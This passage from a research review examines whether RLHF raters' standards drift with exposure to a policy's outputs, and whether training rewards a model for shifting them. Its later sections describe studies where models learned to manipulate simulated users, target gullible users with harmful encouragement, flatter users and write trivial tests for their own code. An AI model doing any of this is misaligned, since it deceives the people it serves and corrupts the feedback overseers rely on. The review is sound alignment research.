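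Experiments have also found assimilation. Vision researchers have found that people's judgment of an image is often pulled toward the images they saw just before, an effect called serial dependence, and have reported it in radiologists too. Familiarity can also shift judgments in favor of what people have seen. Robert Zajonc found in 1968 that people rated unfamiliar words and faces more favorably the more often they had seen them. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true when the statements were repeated in sessions two weeks apart. These familiarity experiments repeated the same items, whereas preference raters seldom see the same answer twice. Raters do see the same phrases, layouts and tone many times a day. It seems plausible that familiarity with a style would have a similar effect, but these experiments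 didn't test that.

If a policy always sounds confident, the two effects could shift the labels in opposite directions. Contrast would make a moderately confident answer seem less confident than it did in the first week. Assimilation would make confidence seem normal, so a tentative answer would look odd. The dot experiments can't show which effect would be stronger when people read long answers.

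### Where the shift is weak or missing

The shift toward leniency without feedback is less reliable than the shift toward strictness with feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. With feedback, they were clearly stricter when 20% of the images were melanomas than when 50% were. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.31 at the lower share and 0.34 at the higher one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

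*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports a similar result with 25 novices and 21 medical professionals. Blast cells are immature white blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia. When these cells became rarer, both groups became stricter if they received feedback, though the professionals did so less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. Studies of face matching without feedback are also mixed. In the three that the paper reviews, people became more lenient in one, slightly more lenient in another, and didn't change in the third. The paper also notes that people who know a target is rare become stricter even without feedback.

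Their review suggests that the lenient shift occurs most reliably for categories without a clear standard, such as "blue" or "unethical". Much of what preference raters judge, including tone and helpfulness, also lacks a clear standard. The shift may be weaker for factual questions, such as whether a citation exists.

A related finding failed to replicate. Devine and colleagues reported in 2022 that young women called more ambiguous bodies overweight as images of thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, an organization that reruns recent psychology experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women, about half as many as in the original. The replication's estimate of the key interaction was 0.53, compared with 3.85 originally, and the confidence interval included zero. The replicators think the design was mostly responsible. Judgments were most likely to shift for bodies with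 a body mass index of roughly 23 to 32, but the experiment counted everything above 20 as overweight. Once 94% of the images were thin, participants rarely saw the bodies they were most likely to judge differently. The result is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but it shows that a shift in standards is hard to detect without enough borderline items.

Ammalainen and Eppinger (2026) note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect. Albrecht and Spektor report that it seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's. Raters who see the same outputs might therefore not all shift their standards in the same way, and a mixed pool could have a smaller average shift than the student samples suggest.

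### From feedback to labels to trained networks

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, traced a shift in human judgment through to the models trained on the labels. In contests they ran on DiagnosUs, 290 people looked for blast cells. About two thirds of the images in each contest represented the unlabeled images in a real project, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were gold-standard images, which determined who won the prizes and for which participants learned the correct answer right after responding. Blasts appeared in 20% of the gold-standard images for some participants and in 50% for others.

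When 20% of the gold-standard images were blasts, as in the unlabeled stream, the average participant missed about 35–40% of the blasts in that stream and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. With balanced gold-standard images and the same stream, participants missed fewer blasts and flagged more normal cells, which made the two error rates more even. Balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images a participant saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the feedback and how much from seeing more blasts.

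The researchers combined nine people's yes-or-no answers on each image to make training labels. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the combined labels missed 28% of the blasts. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24% of the blasts in new images, significantly more than classifiers trained on labels from participants with balanced feedback. The classifiers therefore learned most, but not all, of the labelers' bias. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced the misses in both the labels and the classifiers.

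This is good evidence that the items people see while labeling can change a trained model. But the participants classified images with known answers, and the researchers chose the feedback. In on-policy collection, the policy would supply the items, and a reward model would learn from the labels.

Taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which some students judged cells knowing that only 10% of them were blasts. The average student missed 51.1% of the blasts, and majority votes missed even more. Suppose three people judge a blast independently, each with a probability p of recognizing it. The chance that at least two of them do is

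p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is greater than p only when p is above one half. Under the same assumption, larger groups amplify the difference:

| Each person's chance of missing a blast | Majority of three misses it | Majority of seven misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

The same arithmetic applies to preference labels if a developer takes a majority vote before fitting the reward model. In the earlier tone example, a higher weight on confidence raised the chance that a rater picks the confident answer from 43% to 52%. With seven independent raters per pair, the chance that the majority picks it would rise from 35% to 54%, a shift of nineteen points instead of nine. If the reward model were fitted to the individual choices, the shift in its training data would stay at nine points.

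### Choosing between two responses

In these experiments, people classified one item at a time, whereas preference raters usually choose between two responses. If a rater becomes stricter about both responses by the same amount, the choice between them doesn't change. In the standard model from signal detection theory, the probability of correctly picking the target out of two items is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it doesn't depend on the criterion. In the visual search studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, rare targets changed the criterion but had no reliable effect on d′. Pairwise comparison should therefore largely remove the criterion shift, which is the best-documented effect of exposure.

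Pairwise comparison might not remove all of the effect of shifting standards, because comparing two long answers involves many smaller judgments, such as whether a claim counts as an error or a caveat as padding. Suppose answer A is more complete than answer B, which is worth one point to the rater, but A also contains two questionable claims. Each claim lowers A's score by a point if the rater counts it as an error. If the rater does so 20% of the time, A wins about 64% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the policy then improves, clear errors become rare, and the rater starts counting questionable claims as errors 60% of the time, A wins only about 45%. The change doesn't cancel because only A contains questionable claims.

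This mechanism is an inference from the single-item results, and neither the dot experiments nor the medical ones tested it. If it does occur, it isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer may want raters to become stricter as the obvious mistakes disappear. But it would create a problem for the reward model, which would be trained on labels based on two different standards as if they reflected the same one.

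Some of the judgments developers collect are much closer to those in the experiments. Labeling a response as harmful or acceptable is a yes-or-no judgment of a single item, so a shift in the criterion would affect those labels directly. A shift could also affect comparisons when workers rate how strong their preference is. Anthropic's team dropped the comparisons that workers rated weakest, so a change in what workers considered a slight preference would have changed which comparisons were used in training.

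### Longer texts and longer projects

A dot stays on the screen for half a second, while comparing two long answers can take several minutes. Raters have time to reread, check a claim or consult the guidelines, which might keep them from judging an answer by contrast with what they read earlier. But telling the students to be consistent didn't stop their judgments of the dots from shifting, and judgments of the ethics proposals shifted even though people could take as long as they liked. Long answers also vary in many ways at once, so a rater may not notice that one trait has become more common. None of these studies used texts long enough to show which of these factors matters most.

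Wolfe provides a little more evidence about how long a shift lasts, comparing 2,080 pairs of successive blocks of 80 images, some minutes apart and others days apart. When a block included feedback, people were stricter in the next block if melanomas had been rare and more lenient if they had been common. These effects were small to moderate, but they lasted through the whole next block and didn't clearly fade with the time between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. So the evidence for lasting change comes from people who were learning from correct answers, which preference raters seldom get.

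The medical professionals may have had a longer-lasting shift before the blood cell experiment. Those who began without feedback started with an average criterion of 0.37, which is stricter than neutral, compared with 0.04 for novices. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that this may reflect experience of settings where blasts are rare. But they don't know how common blasts were in the professionals' own work, and medical training could also have made the professionals cautious.

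Even a short-lived shift in raters' standards can affect the labels throughout an RLHF project that lasts months, because raters see more of the policy's outputs every working day. If standards depend only on recent items, they will follow the current policy's outputs and return to normal when those outputs change. If the effect accumulates, raters could still be applying standards they acquired from a policy the developer replaced weeks ago. Retesting raters after a few weeks away from the project would help distinguish these two possibilities.

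## Evidence from people who judge language model outputs

Researchers could test whether a policy changes how its raters judge outputs by randomly assigning raters to different policies for several weeks and then having everyone judge the same items. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people grading a few outputs in one sitting and companies' statistics on months of labeling. Experiments on how AI systems influence their users also give some idea of how large a shift in raters' judgments might be and how long it might last.

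### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine practitioners who use language models in commercial products. The participants evaluated a model that extracts entities, such as company names, from tweets. They wrote criteria for a good output and marked individual outputs as good or bad. Some stopped after ten grades, while others kept going for up to ten minutes.

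Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied on this, both wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, a term that covers changes in what people say they are looking for, even if no label changes. But some participants also changed grades they had already given, which is rater drift. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. If a rater did this in an RLHF project, the labels would look more stable than the rater's opinions were.

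The proper-noun rule moved closer to what the model was already doing, which resembles assimilation in the laboratory studies, but the added criteria gave participants more reasons to reject an output. The study was too small to show which direction is more common, and it had no comparison group.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria if they had kept grading for another hour or two, because the criteria had adapted to the particular outputs. They expect that replacing the model could change the criteria again. They compare their participants to teachers who revise a rubric as they discover common mistakes. A teacher can regrade the first essays under the new rubric, but Anthropic and Meta kept early labels in their reward models' training data.

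These participants worked out their own criteria, whereas raters often have written guidelines. But Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, so they were more like these participants than like raters with a detailed rulebook.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded people's criteria for a good answer before and after they saw model outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five math teachers, and ten people who had received nutrition advice or tutoring. Each participant read three prompts from the relevant field, such as a request for breakfast recommendations, and wrote criteria. They then read three model answers to each prompt and revised or added to their criteria.

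Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The math teachers went from no criteria about visual layout to an average of 1.8. Many of the new criteria described features of the answers people had just read. After reading an answer that began by calling a food a poor choice, one dietitian added the criterion that answers should give the verdict right away. Experts and lay users started with different priorities, but their criteria became more alike at this stage.

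Szymanski and colleagues question how much of this is genuine drift. The answers may have reminded participants of things they had always cared about, or participants may have overfitted by tailoring their criteria to the nine answers they had read. In RLHF, a rater who has remembered that clarity is important will probably keep rewarding it when the policy changes, but overfitted criteria would change again with each new policy.

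The study can't separate these explanations, because participants didn't apply their revised criteria to other models' answers. It also recorded participants' criteria but not their grades, so the new criteria might not have changed any grades. And since every participant read the answers, some of the added criteria may be ones people would have thought of without reading them.

The convergence is still relevant to RLHF. Szymanski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people who update their beliefs based on the same information tend to move in the same direction. If raters on one project did this, their judgments would shift together, and adding more raters wouldn't average out the shift.

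### A rise in close calls at Meta

Meta's work on Llama 2, released in 2023, produced a rare public record of how preference ratings changed over a project. Annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000. For each pair, they chose a response and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". Over time, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell.

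Meta attributed this to its improving models, which left annotators choosing between two responses of similarly high quality. That is plausible and may well account for most of the rise. However, the ratings would look the same if annotators had changed how they used the categories. Suppose annotators choose "negligibly better" whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold t, and the differences across all pairs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The share of pairs in that category is then

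2Φ(t/s) − 1

The result depends only on the ratio of t to s. If the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the share rises from about 20% to 38%. This happens if either the responses become half as far apart or the annotators' threshold doubles while the responses stay the same. The other categories don't help distinguish these causes, because doubling all the thresholds has the same effect on every category as halving s.

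The thresholds could also have moved in the opposite direction. As large differences became rare, annotators might have started to call smaller ones significant, much as students started to call purplish dots blue. In that case, the responses would have become even more similar than the ratings suggest.

During the project, Meta also moved annotators from fairly simple prompts to more complex ones, brought in more annotators, and deliberately collected more conversations with several turns. The average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or parts of words). When buying example answers for instruction tuning, Meta also noticed that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. Researchers can't separate all these influences using ratings of new pairs. If Meta had repeated some first-week pairs in the last week, it could have checked whether the annotators'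 use of the categories had changed.

The categories mattered for training as well. Meta added a margin m to the usual reward model loss:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

In one version that Meta tested, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the last category. If an annotator prefers the same response but calls it "slightly better" instead of "better", the margin halves and training pushes the two scores less far apart. A change in thresholds can therefore affect this reward model even if every choice between responses stays the same.

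### Reward models that go out of date

Nie and colleagues report more detailed data from Meta's AI characters. Between September and December 2024, they trained a series of reward models, each on all the comparisons available by then, and tested every model on every batch. In each cell of the table below, the first number is accuracy on comparisons from finished conversations, and the second is accuracy on comparisons from live chats. Guessing would give 50%.

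| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

On batches collected after their training data, the reward models' accuracy was about 55–60% for finished conversations and 50–55% for live chats. Disagreement between annotators can't explain most of this low accuracy. For example, when the team added the October batch to the training data, accuracy on October's finished conversations rose from 57% to 72%, so the labels followed a pattern that a model could learn but that the September model hadn't learned.

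A change in the annotators' standards is one possible reason. But they were also comparing different outputs, since Meta kept deploying new models. The prompts may have changed too, because they came from recent conversations and the characters gained the ability to generate images over these months. The team also changed the questions it asked annotators in response to user feedback, new features and the models' mistakes. Turnover among the annotators could also have contributed.

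The bottom row of the table is some evidence against a large change in standards. The December model predicted September's labels about as well as the September model did, even though it had also been trained on three later batches. If annotators had started reversing their choices on similar pairs, the later data should have lowered accuracy on the earlier batches. Nie and colleagues take the result as a sign that labels from different months were compatible, which they credit to keeping the annotation guidelines mostly the same.

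This evidence is limited because a reward model can sometimes detect roughly when a response was written. For example, annotators might like emojis in September but be tired of them by December, when the outputs contain many more. A large model could fit both sets of labels by rewarding emojis in responses with few of them and penalizing them in responses with many. Its accuracy would stay high in both months, so the table wouldn't show that the annotators had changed their minds.

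A modest shift would also be hard to see in accuracy figures based on one label per pair. In a separate experiment, the team had three annotators judge each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%. On labels from one randomly chosen annotator per pair, accuracy stayed at about 59–60% with or without training. If single labels are noisy enough to hide most of the benefit of training, they could easily hide a small change in standards.

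Nie and colleagues document a case in which a policy's outputs changed the labeling rules. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of the characters, and the team brought it back down in versions 13 to 15 by adjusting the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. The policy affected the standard through the developer, who noticed a problem and told annotators to judge differently. The correction was sensible, and it shows that labels can change without any gradual or unconscious change in the raters.

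### Asking the same person again

Researchers usually can't look for rater drift in old preference data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets. PRISM, one of the datasets in their study, contains some repeated ratings, which show how inconsistent people can be without any obvious influence from a policy.

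The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same prompt and response more than once, with scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator probably had no real preference. In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, such as when judging a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

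A rater who changes one answer after a month on a project hasn't necessarily changed standards. Random inconsistency should shift about as many labels in one direction as in the other, whereas a change in standards should shift the labels on similar items in the same direction. Telling them apart requires many repeated items or many raters.

However, inconsistent raters sometimes lean in one direction. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance in each person's ratings on a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 suggests that the person had no particular view on the theme. People with ratios above the median rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average than people below it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating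 was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated majority votes by panels of five. The counts in their appendix make the 18.6% of reversed verdicts hard to interpret. Panels of the more consistent annotators disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent ones did so on 11. If the 18.6% covers only the 17 prompts, there were about 91 prompts in total. If it combines both counts, there were about 150, and leaving out inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

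Who does the rating can affect the labels substantially. If a vendor replaced some of its raters during a project, the majority verdicts could change without any individual changing their mind, and statistics like those from Llama 2 would not distinguish this from rater drift. The PluriHarms ratings concern single prompts, so the same replacement might have less effect on comparisons between responses. The ratings also include no record of what the annotators had read beforehand, so they can't show whether exposure to a policy makes people less consistent.

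### Changes in opinion after using AI

Experiments on AI users come closer to measuring the effect of exposure, because researchers can decide who uses which system. In one experiment, published by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in 2024, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They leaned slightly toward "sad", and an algorithm trained on their answers leaned further in the same direction. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers began to lean toward "sad" too.

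The loop resembles RLHF in that human judgments trained a model whose outputs then changed other people's judgments. But participants saw the algorithm's answer to the question they were answering. The equivalent in RLHF would be showing raters which response the reward model prefers. Raters who see only the two responses get a weaker cue about how to judge them.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested a less direct influence in 2023. They had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey. The survey came right after the writing task, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

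In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment about as long as a typical preference-data contract. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

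Most preference raters are more like the covert group, since they read outputs that contain no argument for a particular standard. This suggests that long exposure alone may have little effect. But the chatbot could present its arguments only when the topic came up, whereas raters see the policy's tone and layout in almost every item. People may also hold political opinions more firmly than views on how many caveats an answer should have. The laboratory studies found the most reliable shifts in categories without a clear standard, so the political result could underestimate the effect on raters.

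Even a one-percentage-point shift could matter after optimization. Suppose raters at first choose each of two responses half the time, and after eight weeks they choose the more confident one 51% of the time. The fitted score difference is only 0.04, but with the same reference model and penalty as in the earlier tone example, the ideal policy produces the confident response about 60% of the time. The developer would probably not notice the change in the raters' choices, because it is smaller than the standard error for 1,000 labels. The size of the shift comes from a political question, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a preference rater.

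Persuasion by AI also tends to fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a September 2026 follow-up with participants whom an AI or a human had earlier tried to persuade. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a study of donations, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. If shifts in rater standards fade as these shifts in opinion did, a rater who left a project for a few months would return with most of the shift gone.

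*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's positions on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. If reading a model's outputs made raters less sure of their standards, they might mark more pairs as "negligibly better/unsure", which would contribute to the rise in that rating that Meta attributed to better models. No experiment has tested this with preference raters.

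## Whether training rewards a model for shifting its raters

Even if reading a policy's outputs changes raters' standards, the change may be accidental. Raters might get used to a confident tone because their model happens to have one. Such drift can go in any direction and may lower the policy's scores, for example if raters tire of the tone. Steering, by contrast, is a shift that training reinforces because it raises the policy's reward. It would move raters' standards toward outputs the policy can easily produce, and better optimization would make it stronger.

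Standards can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that people's moral choices may shift over time, and that a model trained on choices from one period may then fail to predict later ones.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. An incentive to cause one is present if doing so would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. In RLHF, an incentive to shift raters is probably often present, since some standards are easier to satisfy than others. Whether it is hidden depends on how the developer trains the policy.

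### Why a frozen reward model hides the incentive

Within a single reinforcement learning run, the reward model gives each response a fixed score. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy moves in the direction

E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

so responses with high scores become more likely. The raters don't appear in this expression. Suppose two responses have the same score, but one of them would make its readers fonder of confident answers. Both get the same reinforcement, and in most cases nobody reads either of them. DPO has the same property, because its labels already exist when training starts.

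Ordinary iterated RLHF repeats this procedure. If the fourth round's outputs make raters easier to please in the fifth, the fifth policy may score higher, but no algorithm credits the outputs that caused the change. Gauthier and colleagues' proposed correction takes the next reward model into account but treats human utility as fixed.

Influence within a single comparison is a partial exception. Raters choose after reading both responses, so a response could persuade a rater to judge it by a different standard. If one kind of response reliably wins this way, the reward model learns to score it highly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues) makes this point, comparing standard RLHF to asking people for a verdict after the system has finished influencing them. The rater's standard only has to change until they choose. Any effect on later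 comparisons is a side effect that training did not reward.

### A model of preferences that change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which adds a set Θ of cognitive states that a person might be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

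T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they evaluate an action, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. For a rater, it would include how much weight they give to a confident tone.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards depend on his state.

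| Bob's current state | Reward for showing conspiracy theories | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

The real-time objective evaluates each step by the person's reward function at that step, and adds up the results:

Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Over two steps, showing conspiracy theories earns −100 and then 100, for a total of 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing them earns a total of 100, while doing nothing earns 30. Influencing Bob this way is therefore optimal for any horizon longer than two steps, although at the start he would want the system never to do it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come close to optimizing this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

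The initial-reward objective evaluates every step by the reward function the person started with, R_{θ_0}. If Bob starts in his natural state, the optimal system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and pulls him back if he loses interest, which is called reward lock-in. Relearning Bob's preferences every so often may not help, because while he is locked in he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

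Optimizing the initial-reward objective can also change the preferences it starts from. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet, which makes him stop wanting to be one.

A developer who fits a reward model to first-week labels and uses it for every later policy is roughly following the initial-reward objective. Training then doesn't reward the policy for changing the raters' preferences, but the policy also doesn't benefit from anything the raters learn after the first week.

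It isn't obvious which standards the developer should use. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under all the reward functions that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous, and so is Diana's. When she is tired, Diana doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has energy. The two cases have identical numbers, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might approve of nudging Diana, so we can't decide from the mathematics which version of a person to satisfy. Similarly, raters who care more about tone in the fifth week than in the first may have learned what makes an answer easy to use or become used to one model's habits, and the same DR-MDP could describe either case.

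The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either rewards questionable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

### Making raters more generous

One of the paper's counterexamples bears on whether developers should collect comparisons or ratings. In the person's first state, doing nothing is worth 5 and influencing the person is worth 0. Influence moves the person to a second state, where the same actions are worth 25 and 20. The person prefers doing nothing by the same amount in both states. But over two steps, the real-time objective favors influencing the person first, because the person then rates both actions higher. The total is 0 + 25 = 25, compared with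 5 + 5 = 10 for doing nothing twice.

With scores out of ten or thumbs-up ratings, the policy could receive this gain. In pairwise comparisons, the extra 20 points apply to both responses and cancel, just as uniform strictness does, so a policy could gain only by making raters care more about a trait it can easily produce.

### A two-round example

In the earlier tone example, the confident answer's score equals the weight raters give to tone, which starts at 0.2, and the accurate answer always scores 0.5. Both scores are relative to a reference answer that scores 0 on each trait, so they mean the same thing in every round. Suppose the policy produces only one kind of answer in each round, and that reading a round of confident answers raises the raters' tone weight to 1.0, while reading a round of accurate answers leaves it at 0.2.

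| Round 1 answers | Round 2 answers | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accurate | Confident | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Confident | Accurate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Confident | Confident | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A one-round learner maximizes each round's score separately. It produces accurate answers in the first round because they score 0.5 and the alternative scores 0.2. The raters' standards don't change, so it does the same in the second round. A two-round learner maximizes the total score. It gives up 0.3 points in the first round to gain 0.5 in the second, and the raters' standards change.

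The result depends on how far exposure moves the weight. If the weight rises only to 0.6, the confident answers earn 0.8 over two rounds, so the two-round learner doesn't try to shift the raters either. After the first round, the confident answers gain only 0.1 points per round over the alternative, so their total takes five rounds to move ahead. If reading confident answers makes raters tired of them, shifting the raters this way never increases the total reward.

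Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite, deterministic cases with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, then under the real-time objective every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. The size of the gain affects only how long the horizon must be.

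Running ordinary RLHF twice trains the model on each round's reward separately. To train it to maximize reward across both rounds, the setup has to credit the second round's reward to the first round's outputs. Several training setups do this or come close.

### Conversations in which early turns earn later rewards

Training on whole conversations can credit a turn for a reward that arrives several turns later. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training agents that interact with users, includes a common method for this called reward-to-go, which credits each turn with the rewards from that turn onward. An early question that makes a later success possible therefore gets reinforced. If the same person reads the early turns and supplies the later rewards, an early turn that changes their standards can get reinforced in the same way.

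The closest experiment with language models used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected conversations between the latest version of a Llama 3 model and another model that played the users and rated the conversations. They then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones. In a two-turn task, users asked for advice about something harmful they were thinking of trying for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and might rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

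In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, the policy influenced a user in the first turn and received a better rating from the same user in the second. The policy changed what the user did, not the user's standards for judging answers, and the researchers describe the setup as unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what better long-horizon methods would do.

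In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a model that could influence its evaluation more directly. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored by how many of those tests it passed. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The measured reward rose, but the code did badly on separate high-quality tests. The experiment shows that a language model can learn in training to prepare an easy evaluation for itself, even without being told to. However, the criteria here were test cases, and changing a person's standards is presumably slower and less predictable.

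### Users who supply the reward

When a developer trains on live user feedback, the people who have read the most outputs also supply the reward. They usually rate single responses, so if they become more generous overall, the reward rises. In a comparison between two responses, that increase would cancel out.

The policy may also have a good deal of information about its raters. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users discussed their problems with a therapy chatbot, and only 2% of them gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it responded appropriately to almost everyone else. It could recognize them even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

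Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its response, so it can learn only what works on average. Williams and colleagues name one main exception: setups where annotators chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The model can then adapt its responses to what the rater wrote earlier in the conversation.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is strong evidence that user feedback can push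 a deployed model toward agreeableness, but it doesn't show that the model changed anyone's standards, since many people like agreement from the first message.

Some newer systems infer satisfaction from what the user does next. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that treats its last response as more successful if the user moves on without correcting it or repeating a preference. The assistant uses this signal to update a stored profile of the user, not the language model itself. The same signal could train a policy, but it doesn't distinguish a satisfied user from one who has stopped correcting the assistant because they no longer expect it to follow instructions.

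### Choosing among models that have already shifted their raters

A developer can reward influence by choosing the best of several trained models, even without computing gradients over several rounds. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by one point. Agents trained only on their immediate reward should have learned to defect, and with a plain policy-gradient algorithm they almost always did.

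The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still optimizing only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate did better later and so were copied more often.

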